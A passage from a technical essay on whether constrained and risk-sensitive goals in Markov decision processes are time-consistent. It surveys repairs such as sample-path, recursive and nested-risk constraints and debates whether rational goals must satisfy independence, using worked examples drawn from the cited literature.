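Commitment and equilibrium planning both leave the goal as it is. A designer can instead choose a goal under which re-planning always confirms the plan. Osogami and Morimura look for such goals. They divide a goal into an objective, which ranks plans, and a constraint, which a plan either meets or breaks, and they put one condition on each:

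- *Objective:* it is optimality-consistent, as defined earlier, so a plan that is sure to rank at least as high as another tomorrow, and may rank higher, ranks higher today.
- *Constraint:* a plan that meets the constraint today will still meet it tomorrow, whatever happens in between.

By the theorem, a goal that satisfies both conditions is time-consistent in every process with finitely many states and steps, if the state records the past.

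### The proof and a gap in it

Suppose a plan is not optimal in some state $s$ that it may reach tomorrow. If it breaks the constraint in $s$, it already breaks the constraint today, so it is not optimal today either.

If the old plan's continuation meets the constraint in $s$, some other continuation must score higher there. A new plan can switch to this continuation in $s$ and copy the old plan everywhere else. Tomorrow the agent will rank the new plan higher in $s$ and equally high in every other state, so it ranks the new plan higher today. The old plan is therefore not optimal today. This is Bellman's argument without adding up rewards, and it requires only that an improvement in one branch counts as an improvement overall.

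However, the new plan must also meet the constraint today, and Osogami and Morimura do not check that it does. Their condition ensures that a plan that meets the constraint today also meets it tomorrow, but the proof also requires the converse.

A small example shows that the gap matters. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent receives 0, and if it lands tails, the agent chooses between 2 and 10. The agent maximises its mean reward, subject to the variance being at most 4 both now and in every later state. Before the toss, a plan to take 10 has a variance of 25, so an agent that doesn't randomise plans to take 2. Once the coin has landed tails, no uncertainty remains, so either choice has zero variance and the agent takes 10. It therefore abandons its plan even though the goal meets both conditions.

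The theorem holds if we add a third condition, that any plan certain to meet the constraint tomorrow also meets it today. Some common risk limits violate this condition. Chow and Pavone describe a plan that today violates a limit on the average of its worst outcomes, although it will meet that limit in every state it can reach tomorrow.

Osogami and Morimura propose the same kind of strengthened variance limit for their traveller. The variance of her journey must stay below 360 at departure and at every later point. This limit removes the inconsistency by ruling out all five of her plans. Three exceed it at departure, and the other two use the direct road in busy traffic, where the variance is 1,024.

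### In what sense the conditions are necessary

Suppose a plan can meet a constraint today and break it tomorrow. If the objective is indifferent between all plans, this plan is optimal today, as is every other plan that meets the constraint today, so the problem is inconsistent. Now suppose an objective violates its own condition for some plans Y and Z. An agent with only these two plans and no constraint may choose Y today and prefer Z tomorrow.

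A constraint or objective that fails its condition therefore makes re-planning disagree with the plan in some process, when paired with some other objective or constraint. It may still be harmless in a particular process. In the two-state example, the agent that is certain to start in state L has an expected constraint, but re-planning never changes its plan.

Osogami and Morimura give an exact test for a specific pair of objective and constraint. They score a plan that meets the constraint by subtracting a number below all possible values of the objective from the plan's objective value, and they score any plan that breaks the constraint as zero. If every plan counts as optimal when none meets the constraint, the pair is consistent exactly when this combined score satisfies the condition on objectives. The coin example fails this test because the plan to take 10 scores zero today and ranks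 below the plan to take 2, but tomorrow it will rank at least as high after either result and higher after tails.

The table sorts familiar goals by the two original conditions.

| | Satisfies its condition | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Expected return; expected utility, with the accrued return in the state; entropic risk | Variance; average of the worst 20 percent; worst possible cost |
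| Constraint | A cap on the cost of every run; certainty of reaching a goal | A cap on expected cost or variance; a cap on the probability of exceeding a budget; a minimum probability of success below 1 |

The entropic risk of a cost $X$ is $\frac{1}{k}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{kX}]$, which gives large costs extra weight when $k>0$. It satisfies the condition because a lower cost in any branch lowers the average of the exponentials. The worst possible cost fails the condition, but only because of the indifference described earlier. An agent that plans backwards and chooses the lower-cost action in every state still finds a plan that stays optimal.

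### Limits on every run

A sample-path constraint satisfies both the original condition on constraints and the added one. Every run that can occur from today stays within the limit if and only if every run that can occur from tomorrow does. *On constrained Markov decision processes* therefore says that such constraints avoid the violation of Bellman's principle in Haviv's example.

That example then has no feasible policy, because half of all runs end in chain 1. If the designer raises the limit to 0.2, which is the bad share in chain 1, the agent chooses b whether it plans at x or at y. The problem is then consistent, but the limit no longer affects the decision.

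Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, remarks that problems of this type often have no feasible policy. They work better when the limited quantity is something the agent chooses to spend. In his example, a customer who arrives while the server is busy is lost, at a cost. In each period the operator can pay a fee to speed up service, but the total fees must stay within a budget in every run.

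Piunovskiy adds the remaining budget to the state and assigns infinite cost to any run that overspends, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. If the budget has no discounting, the best policy is to pay for faster service whenever the server is busy and the budget allows. An operator with enough money for three periods pays in the first three busy ones. If the operator re-plans after the first of these, with money for two more, the choices stay the same.

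*Saute RL* (2022) applies this method to learning agents. Because the remaining budget is part of the state, one trained policy can work for many budgets. The agent may still exceed its budget during training, and the paper acknowledges that a limit on every run can be too restrictive. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which permits some violations but gives a bound on their size.

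The earlier approach of limiting only what a decision can affect also makes Haviv's example consistent. But it is not enough for the lottery example, because the ticket holder makes one decision after a win and another after a loss. A single limit on the consequences of both still averages over them, so she still plans to squander a win. The limit has to apply to each decision separately. She then saves after a win, and with a 1 percent chance of winning, her average enjoyment falls from 10.4 to 10.2.

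### A budget for every history

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* develops a general rule of this kind. After every history that can occur, the expected cost of the remaining steps must be within a budget $d$. The budget starts at the original limit, and after each step the agent updates it:

$$d' = \frac{d - c}{\gamma}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of the action just taken, given what the agent knew at the time. Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining budget in the next period's terms. With a budget of 5, a cost of 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.95, the new budget is 4.

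Ho and colleagues add this budget to the agent's state, which already contains its beliefs about the world. The current augmented state, the action and the next observation determine the next augmented state. They prove that an optimal policy over these augmented states satisfies Bellman's principle, so the policy is still optimal when the agent re-plans with its remaining budget.

They also prove that the agent never needs to randomise. Suppose it tosses a coin between two actions. The history records which action it took, and the expected cost $F$ of the steps after that action must be within the new budget $d'$. The total expected cost of either action is therefore

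$$c + \gamma F \le c + \gamma d' = d.$$

Since each action fits the budget by itself, the agent can always take the one with the higher expected reward. A result of the toss that uses little of the budget no longer makes room for one that uses a lot, so the agent has no reason to toss again.

This budget differs from the residual constraint, which also includes costs from branches that did not occur. The rover has incurred no cost before it chooses a tunnel, so its budget is still 5 whatever it observes. The residual constraint, however, depends on what the plan would have done after the other observation.

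| Observation of tunnel A | Expected cost of entering A | Residual limit | Recursive budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably rocky | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Probably clear | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The residual limits allow the original plan to enter A in both cases, for a reward of 12. The recursive budget rules out entering A when it is probably rocky, so the best remaining plan is the detour, which earns 10. The rover gives up 2 units of reward by its original standard, but it does not plan on a reward it will later refuse to collect. It can still damage its wheels, since a tunnel that looks clear is rocky one time in five and the budget limits only expected damage.

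The planner that Ho and colleagues wrote for recursive constraints stayed within its budget in all six of their test tasks. It earned more reward than re-planning under the original limit in three tasks and less in the other three. In the five tasks where the committed plan earned a positive reward, the recursive planner earned between 2 and 39 percent less than that plan.

Some of this loss may come from the planner itself. When Ho and colleagues made the limit too loose to have any effect, their planner reached a reward of 14.9 in RockSample (5,7) after 300 seconds, while a standard planner without constraints reached 23.9. They also say their planner may never terminate on some problems.

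Recursive constraints do not help in Haviv's example, because chain 1 exceeds the limit whatever the agent does. Gan and Mandal's version could allow a higher bound in that chain, since their bounds depend on the state, but the designer then has to choose an acceptable bound for each state.

### Caution applied step by step

When the inconsistency comes from a risk measure in the objective, the usual repair is to nest it. The agent first applies the measure to what may happen after the last step, treats the result as a cost, applies the measure again one step earlier, and continues back to the start. With costs $Z_0, Z_1, Z_2$ and one-step measures $\rho_0,\rho_1$, the nested risk is

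$$Z_0 + \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2)\big).$$

This has the same form as Bellman's equation, with $\rho$ in place of the average. Chow and Pavone's *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2013) cites a theorem that every time-consistent risk measure has this form under weak assumptions.

Nesting generally changes the goal. Suppose the traveller minimises the average of the worst 20 percent of journey times. In the nested version, she first computes this average for each of the two traffic conditions, then applies the same measure to the two results. Because traffic is busy with probability 0.2, the second step selects the result for busy traffic if it is larger.

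| Plan | Normal traffic | Worst 20 percent in busy traffic | Nested score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 60 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| A-B′-C | 70 | 160 | 160 | 96 |
| A-B′-B-C | 65 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| A-B′, then through B if normal, directly if busy | 65 | 160 | 160 | 96 |
| A-B′, then directly if normal, through B if busy | 70 | 125 | 125 | 125 |

The direct road takes 160 minutes in total in one fifth of busy journeys, or 4 percent of all journeys. The original measure is the average over all busy journeys, which is 96. The nested measure counts only the worst fifth of the worst fifth, which gives 160, so a traveller who uses it drives A-B-C. She avoids the sure five-minute loss from re-planning, but her journey scores 120 on the original measure rather than the direct road's 96.

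Another problem is that the third and fifth plans tie at 125, although the third is five minutes faster in normal traffic. Nested averages of the worst outcomes can therefore leave an agent indifferent at the start to an improvement it will want later. Osogami and Morimura fix this by mixing the ordinary average with the average of the worst outcomes at each step. Every improvement then affects the plan's value, as long as the ordinary average has positive weight.

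*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that nested measures are typically hard to interpret. In this example, "20 percent" at each of two steps became 4 percent overall, and the effect depends on when information arrives. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* points out that nesting rarely preserves the original goal. Among coherent risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the costs, only the expectation and the maximum equal their own nested versions. Entropic risk also equals its nested version, but it is not coherent, because doubling all costs does not always double the risk.

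The traveller can keep her original measure if she changes the percentage from 20 as she learns more. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a decomposition of this kind. The worst 20 percent of her journeys are the busy ones, so in busy traffic she should average over all outcomes. The direct road then takes 86 minutes and the road through B takes 115, so she keeps to her plan. The new percentage depends on the other branch, as a residual constraint does.

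### Keeping the other branches in the state

Using a nested measure in a constraint does not make the problem consistent. The expectation is itself a nested measure, and Haviv's limit on an expectation is inconsistent. Chow and Pavone therefore add the limit to the state. In state $x$ with limit $r$, the agent chooses an action $u$ and assigns a new limit $r'(x')$ to each possible next state, subject to

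$$d(x,u) + \rho\big(r'(x')\big) \le r,$$

where $d(x,u)$ is the immediate constrained cost. In the lottery with a 10 percent chance of winning, the agent can assign a limit of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, for an average of 0.28. If it keeps the assigned limit when it re-plans, it confirms the original plan. Nothing is lost by the original standard, but an agent that knows only where it is cannot recover the assigned limit.

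In *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) consider an investor who weighs the mean of her final wealth against its variance. They take the state to be the probability distribution of her wealth as seen from the start, rather than her wealth itself. Given a rule for what to do at each level of wealth, this distribution changes predictably and always includes every path her wealth could have taken. Bellman's principle then holds, and the solution is the plan she would commit to at the start.

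On one account, the difference between consistency and inconsistency is a matter of information. But the investor has to keep planning as if she knew only the distribution of her wealth, even though she observes its actual value. This is a form of commitment that she can compute step by step, and it can raise her score considerably. The formulas in one of Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's examples imply that the committed plan scores $1.04^N - 1$ more than a riskless investment over $N$ periods, while the equilibrium strategy scores only $0.04N$ more. After 10 periods the gains are 0.48 for the committed plan and 0.40 for the equilibrium strategy, and after 50 they are 6.1 and 2.0.

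### A goal built around the plan

The later objectives that Shapiro and Li published in November 2026, mentioned earlier, are risk measures built around a given plan. Let $\bar Z$ be the plan's cost in the next step. For each rival policy $\pi$, they take a set of outcomes with positive probability in which the rival's cost is at least $\bar Z$, and restrict the probabilities to this set. Write $R_\pi$ for the original risk measure under these restricted probabilities. The new measure of a cost $Z$ is

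$$\tilde R(Z) = \sup_\pi R_\pi(Z - \bar Z).$$

The plan's own cost always scores $R_\pi(0) = 0$. A rival plan scores at least 0, because the measure includes the outcomes in which the rival does no better than the plan. The plan is therefore optimal at every stage, by backward induction.

We can test what this achieves with two options. Option A always costs 5. Option B costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1. Suppose the original measure is the ordinary average.

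If A is the given plan, the new measure uses the case where B costs 6, so A scores 0 and B scores 1. If B is the given plan, the measure uses the case where B costs nothing, so B scores 0 and A scores 5. Each option is optimal under the measure built for it, although A costs 5 on average and B only 0.6.

The construction can even favour a plan that is certain to be worse. It requires that no rival be uniformly better, but it compares costs only one step at a time. Suppose a shortcut costs nothing today and 100 tomorrow, a careful route costs 1 today and nothing tomorrow, and there is no choice to make tomorrow. The shortcut meets the requirement because its cost today is lower. Under the measure built for it, the shortcut scores 0 and the careful route scores 1.

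This redescribes the plan without repairing the goal. The designer needs the plan before constructing the measure, and so cannot use the measure to find a good plan or expose a bad one. Shapiro and Li note that their measures depend on the given policy, not only on the probabilities of the costs. A useful repair needs a goal that the designer can state and defend before knowing the plan.

### What the repairs cost

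*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) includes a problem that shows how the loss grows as a limit becomes stricter. An agent wants to reach a target and must visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. It starts in one of two equally likely places. From the first, it can visit the checkpoint and then the target with certainty. From the second, it can reach either the checkpoint or the target, but not both.

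The best plan heads for the target with probability 0.2 from the second place. On average, it visits the checkpoint with probability 0.9 and reaches the target with probability 0.6. If the limit must hold separately from each starting place, the average probability of reaching the target falls to 0.55. If it must also hold after each action, or in every run, that probability falls to 0.5, because the agent can never skip the checkpoint.

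The table compares the repairs by the original standard. The losses come from different examples, so their sizes are not comparable with each other.

| Repair | Loss in an example | When it leaves no feasible plan | What the planner must work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-path constraint | Target reached with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6 | When some run must exceed the limit | State and remaining budget |
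| Recursive constraint | Rover earns 10 instead of 12 | When some history must exceed its budget | Beliefs and remaining budget |
| Nested risk objective | Traveller scores 120 instead of 96 | Never, if there is no constraint | Original state |
| Limits assigned to each branch | None | Only when the original problem has none | State and assigned limit, with a new limit to choose for every next state |
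| Distribution as the state | None | Only when the original problem has none | All possible distributions over states |

Stricter limits can also be harder to enforce with penalties. A single limit on an average needs only one Lagrange multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate limit in every state in theory needs a multiplier for each state, so infinitely many if the states form a continuum. Using the same multiplier everywhere is simpler, but it penalises violations at the same rate even in states where avoiding them means giving up much more reward.

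## Whether a rational goal must be time-consistent

A designer who repairs a time-inconsistent goal assumes that the goal was defective. Haviv took this view of constraints on an average, but the problem may instead be how the agent re-plans. To decide, we need to know what makes a goal rational to pursue. One influential answer is that every goal amounts to maximising a summed reward.

### The reward hypothesis

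Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. This is known as the reward hypothesis. If it is true, every goal is time-consistent, because Bellman's principle applies to summed rewards.

Bowling and colleagues work out what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Write $A \succsim B$ if the agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, $A \succ B$ if it likes $A$ more, and $A \sim B$ if it is indifferent. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ is a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. They prove that a summed reward can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

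1. *Completeness:* the agent can compare any two distributions.
2. *Transitivity:* if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
3. *Independence:* for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
4. *Continuity:* if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference:* putting the same step $t$ in front of two options multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

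Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. By independence, she must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. The chocolate is the same in both, so it should not affect her choice. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If she likes apples best and chocolate least, some lottery between the two must be exactly as good to her as a banana.

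The first four axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that an agent satisfying them maximises the expected value of some utility $u$. The fifth then becomes

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where $t\cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by $A$. Let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ alone. The equation turns into $u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, which is a reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

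Without the fifth axiom there is still a reward, but it may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is the change in utility, as in the welfare-augmented process described earlier. The fifth axiom therefore affects how much of its past an agent has to remember. Whether one branch can affect the ranking of options in another depends on independence instead.

### A constrained goal that violates independence

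Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that constrained goals can violate independence. An agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four possible histories. It maximises the expected main reward while keeping the expected limited reward at or above 0.

| History | Main reward | Limited reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let $A$ be an even chance of RL or RR, and let $B$ be LL for certain. $A$ has an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected limited reward of 0, so it meets the limit. $B$ has a limited reward of −1 and breaks it. The agent therefore prefers $A$. Now mix each option equally with RR:

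| Option | Main reward | Limited reward | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing $B$ earns more, so the preference reverses. RR's surplus of the limited reward makes up for $B$'s shortfall, while $A$ meets the limit without it.

The same goal violates continuity. $A$ is better than an even chance of LR or RR, which meets the limit but earns nothing, and that lottery is better than LR, which breaks the limit. Any mixture of $A$ and LR that gives LR a positive probability also breaks the limit, so it is worse than the middle option. With no LR in it, the mixture is just $A$, which is better. No probability makes the agent indifferent. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option here, but RR meets the limit, so their version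 does not work.)

### Sequential consistency

In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that bears directly on re-planning. Let $h$ be the beginning of a history, and let $C[h\to A]$ be the distribution $C$ with whatever followed $h$ replaced by $A$. Sequential consistency requires that

$$h\cdot A \succ h\cdot B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad C[h\to A] \succ C[h\to B].$$

Under this axiom, the agent ranks two continuations of $h$ the same way whether $h$ is only a possibility or has already happened. The paper omits a necessary condition, that $h$ has positive probability under $C$. If $h$ had zero probability, the two distributions on the right would be identical.

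Independence implies this axiom. If $h$ has probability $p$ under $C$, and $D$ is the distribution over the histories that do not begin with $h$, then

$$C[h\to A] = p\,(h\cdot A) + (1-p)\,D, \qquad C[h\to B] = p\,(h\cdot B) + (1-p)\,D.$$

These are mixtures of $h\cdot A$ and $h\cdot B$ with the same third option, so by independence the agent ranks them as it ranks $h\cdot A$ and $h\cdot B$.

The constrained goal violates sequential consistency in the same four-history example. One of the best plans is to toss a coin for the first action and then repeat that action, which gives LL or RR with equal probability. If the coin selects R, the agent can choose R again, as planned, or toss another coin for its second action.

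| Second action after R | Main and limited reward once R has happened | Main and limited reward of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| L or R with equal probability | 0.5 and 0 | 0.75 and −0.5 |

After R has happened, both options meet the limit and the coin toss earns more. At the start, a plan that includes the second toss breaks the limit, so the agent prefers the plan to repeat R.

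Bowling and colleagues accept that someone might reject independence, but think sequential consistency is much harder to reject. The variance example discussed earlier violates sequential consistency, and therefore independence, because the agent's preference reverses once it has received a first reward of 1. They misdiagnose the example when they attribute it to the fifth axiom.

### Goals that no single reward expresses

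Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. Szepesvári instead argues in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the hypothesis is too narrow, because constrained problems are genuine problems. He points out that people usually find it easiest to state what they want using several measures. For example, a government may want to slow a virus while keeping the economy productive, and a robot may have to maintain a success rate while running cheaply and smoothly.

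Szepesvári also argues that a constrained problem, which may require randomisation, cannot in general be turned into an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. Bellman's principle does apply, however, once the state includes an assigned limit. He still recommends giving priority to single-reward methods, because an algorithm for constrained problems can use them as long as it keeps adjusting the weights on the rewards.

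People may find a limit natural to write down without wanting what it implies. Someone who asks for a 90 percent success rate may not have considered whether to let a robot be careless for the rest of a day that has been easy so far.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, extend the negative result to many other goals. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, and they count it as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies as the goal does. They require this because in complex problems an agent rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. If the reward only had to make the right policy optimal, the question would be trivial for deterministic stationary policies, because a designer could reward the agent for each action the policy prescribes. However, the designer would have to know the policy first.

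Their main theorem is that if a single reward can express a goal defined by several expected returns, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. It follows that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can express constrained goals, maximising the smallest expected return, maximising the number of expected returns that reach a threshold, or lexicographic goals, in which a later return matters only when all earlier ones tie.

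To explain why, Skalse and Abate suggest that the best choice under max-min may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. But their definition uses expected returns, so a stationary randomised policy is enough when the rewards share a discount factor. The actual reason is that no single reward can make randomising strictly better than every deterministic policy.

A second theorem shows that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all infinite runs in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent cautious about risk by finding a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old one.

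This result depends on using one fixed discount factor. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary with the transition, which allows some cautious goals. Suppose the rewards are non-negative and undiscounted, and the utility of a total $G$ is $1 - e^{-G}$. If the first reward is $x$ and the rest add up to $G$, then

$$1 - e^{-(x+G)} = (1 - e^{-x}) + e^{-x}\,(1 - e^{-G}),$$

so paying $1 - e^{-x}$ and discounting the rest by $e^{-x}$ expresses the goal exactly.

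A goal that can't be expressed as a scalar reward can still be time-consistent. A lexicographic goal, for example, violates continuity but satisfies independence. Improving one branch therefore improves the whole plan under the same order of priority, so the best plan remains best as it is carried out.

| Goal | Axioms it can violate | Does re-planning confirm the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of expected returns | None | Yes |
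| Lexicographic order of expected returns | Continuity | Yes |
| Expected utility of returns | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if the agent counts its accrued return |
| Smallest expected return | Independence | Not in general |
| Expected return under an expected constraint | Independence and continuity | Not in general |

The reward hypothesis is therefore stronger than the claim that rational goals are time-consistent. Someone can reject the hypothesis because of lexicographic goals and still think a rational agent must satisfy independence.

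### The argument from inconsistency to irrationality

The case against time-inconsistent goals has four premises:

1. An agent re-plans when it reaches a new situation.
2. When it re-plans, it ignores the branches that did not occur.
3. If its goal is time-inconsistent, re-planning in this way can make it lose for sure.
4. A rational goal cannot make an agent lose for sure.

If all four are true, a time-inconsistent goal is not rational. Critics have challenged each of them.

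**Re-planning.** The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the first premise. His resolute agent carries out a plan because it has adopted it, even when it would choose differently if starting afresh. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating* traces this idea to McClennen's work of 1988 and 1990 and to Machina, and notes that it preserves dynamic consistency.

A resolute agent must still track what it would have done in other situations. The usual version of this approach, which the same paper calls committed updating, treats those other choices as fixed. For a constrained goal, this means satisfying the residual constraint.

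Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, defends the first premise. He argues that people seldom make irrevocable decisions, so a theory of choice has to allow for a change of mind. An earlier recommendation does not bind the agent once they face a smaller problem, unless keeping a resolution matters in itself. In that case, the description of the outcome should include whether the agent kept the resolution.

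His argument is stronger for people than for machines. A trained policy that maps states to actions does not re-plan, and its designer may never face the later decision. Such a designer ranks whole policies once, before the run begins. But if the designer can intervene halfway through, it again matters whether the goal is time-consistent.

Machina rejects the second premise, that an agent should ignore branches that did not occur. In his view, a risk that an agent has run can still matter even if it did not materialise. Bearing a risk is like consuming a good, and past consumption can affect what someone wants next. The mother with one treat can therefore refuse a second toss because the losing child has already had a fair chance.

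Hammond replies that the description of an outcome should include anything relevant about the past. Getting the treat after a fair toss is then a different outcome from getting it because one is the favourite. He calls it "almost tautological" that, when outcomes are described this fully, an agent should choose at a later point as it would if the remaining problem were the whole problem.

Hammond combines this consistency condition with two others. The theory must cover every finite decision tree, and the agent's choice must depend only on which distributions over outcomes are available, not on the shape of the tree. He proves that these three conditions imply independence. Two trees illustrate the main idea. In the first, a coin is tossed, and the agent chooses between $A$ and $B$ if it lands heads and gets $C$ if it lands tails. By consistency, the agent chooses after heads as it would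 if it were simply offered $A$ or $B$. In the second tree, the agent chooses between $A$ and $B$ before the toss, but still gets $C$ on tails. Both trees offer the same distributions, so the agent must choose the same way in both, as independence requires.

An agent that violates independence must therefore give up one of these conditions. A resolute agent gives up consistency in the later problem, because after heads it does not choose as it would if the remaining choice were the whole problem. A naive or sophisticated agent gives up indifference to the shape of the tree, because the result depends on whether it chooses before or after the toss. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* also studies how far independence follows from more basic principles about behaviour in decision trees.

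Hammond advises enlarging the description of outcomes, but if an outcome may include everything that might have happened, almost any behaviour counts as consistent. He accepts that his principle then becomes a tautology, and would rather debate which features of an outcome matter. But his theory must also cover every decision tree, including impossible ones, such as a tree in which the mother hands over the treat without a toss and the outcome is "treat after a fair toss".

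His question about what matters still helps with particular cases. A child may reasonably care that she had a fair chance. Rocks damage a rover's wheels equally whether or not the tunnel might have looked clear, so that possibility gives a single rover no reason to drive over them.

The example of the traveller who always arrives five minutes late supports the third premise, but the reversal in Haviv's example does not produce a sure loss like the traveller's. To show that the weakness is general, we can offer the agent a sequence of trades.

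Suppose a machine makes the choices in the four-history example and picks the first action by tossing a coin. After L it chooses L, and after R it tosses again. The expected main reward is 0.75 and the other expected reward is −0.5, which breaks the limit. For a fee of 0.1, taken from the main reward, the agent can set the machine to choose R after R. The expected rewards then become 0.4 and 0, which meets the limit, so the agent pays the fee.

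If the first action is R, the agent re-plans. The machine will now choose R, which gives a main reward of 0 from here on. The agent gives up another 0.1 to restore the second toss, which brings the expected rewards from here on to 0.4 and 0. The machine now runs exactly as it would have at the beginning, but the agent has given up 0.1 if the first action was L and 0.2 if it was R.

The same trades work against any naive agent that strictly prefers one continuation before reaching a branch and another after reaching it, if small fees do not change those preferences. A sophisticated agent avoids them because it knows it would undo the first change, so it doesn't pay for it. But foresight may not make its choices coherent. According to *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* (University of Warwick), which summarizes a 1976 paper by Hammond, the choices of naive and sophisticated agents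 with changing tastes are unlikely to correspond to any preference relation.

Hill (2020) objects to an earlier step, the claim that agents who do not maximise expected utility must choose between dynamic consistency and ignoring other branches. He uses a well-known example with an urn of red, green and blue balls, in which people typically know the share of red balls but not of green or blue. The payoffs are in millions of dollars.

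| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, option 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First pair, option 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second pair, option 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second pair, option 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Many people choose option 2 in the first pair and option 1 in the second, because these have known chances of winning. If they then learn that the ball is not blue, the two pairs become the same choice between red and green, so one of their preferences seems bound to reverse. Hill argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is wrong and that a better one removes the conflict. A new definition would not help the traveller or the agent with the machine, who know all the probabilities and lose time or reward whatever we call their behaviour.

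The fourth premise, which blames the goal for the loss, is the weakest. A committed agent with the same constrained goal pays the first fee, keeps the setting and stays within its limit. The loss comes from combining the goal with a way of pursuing it, so the argument shows only that the combination is irrational. An agent that maximises the expected utility of its returns can also lose if it forgets what it has collected, but we blame the forgetting. Defenders can answer that this agent only has to remember what happened, whereas a constrained agent has to remember things that never happened.

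The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a more general defence of agents that violate independence. Her risk-weighted agents care about how good and bad outcomes are spread as well as about their average utility. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects arguments by Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Briggs argues that other agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. The agents considered here do lose that tool, since they cannot solve each branch separately, but a goal can be hard to plan for without being irrational.

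### What each side must accept

Anyone who requires independence must accept that if $X \succsim Y$, no lottery between $X$ and $Y$ is strictly better than $X$. On this view, tossing a coin to choose between two equally deserving people is no better than simply picking one of them, unless the fairness of the toss counts as part of the outcome.

They must also replace limits on averages with, for example, a fixed penalty, a strict priority or a limit on every run. In the four-history example, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of the limited reward makes LL and RL worth $1-\lambda$ and RR worth $\lambda$. If the penalty is below 0.5, the agent always chooses LL or RL and breaks the limit. If it is above 0.5, the agent always chooses RR and earns no main reward. At exactly 0.5, the agent has no reason to prefer the mixture that the constrained goal requires. The designer must either give up that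 mixture or add something to the state.

Those who accept time-inconsistent goals must accept that two agents with the same goal, state and options can be right to act differently because of events that never happened. They must also explain why the later agent should keep to the plan when applying the same goal afresh recommends something else. For a company under a regulator's cap, the explanation is that the other processes actually exist. For a single run, the explanation has to be that the original point of view has authority over later ones. They must then say which moment counts as the start, because a plan made a day earlier would have averaged over more branches and might have required a different action now.

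## Long horizons: starting dates, irreversible branches and unequal discounting

A limit on an average is incomplete until someone specifies when the averaging begins. In Haviv's example, an agent at y must choose a if the averaging starts at x, but it chooses b if the averaging starts at y. Suppose the process had one earlier stage, from which it moved to x with probability 0.5 and otherwise entered a chain with no bad states. If the averaging starts at that stage, that chain leaves part of the limit unused, so the agent again chooses b at y.

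| Start of the average | Largest bad share allowed at y | Choice at y |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | 0.3 | b |
| x | 0.05 | a |
| y | 0.125 | b |

The agent has the same options, the same rewards and the same limit of 0.125 in all three rows. Adding an earlier stage could reverse the choice again, so looking further back does not bring the agent closer to one right answer. For a company under a regulator's cap, the accounting period determines the starting date, but a single agent has no such period unless its designer specifies one.

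Osogami and Morimura call this dependence on the start "rather controversial". In their traffic example, two travellers at B′ in busy traffic have the same goal and differ only in its starting date. The one who planned at A takes the direct road, while the one who starts at B′ goes through B.

### Restarts and successors

An agent that restarts halfway through a task, loses its memory, or takes over a task from another agent is in the newcomer's position. How much this matters depends on what the earlier agent leaves behind.

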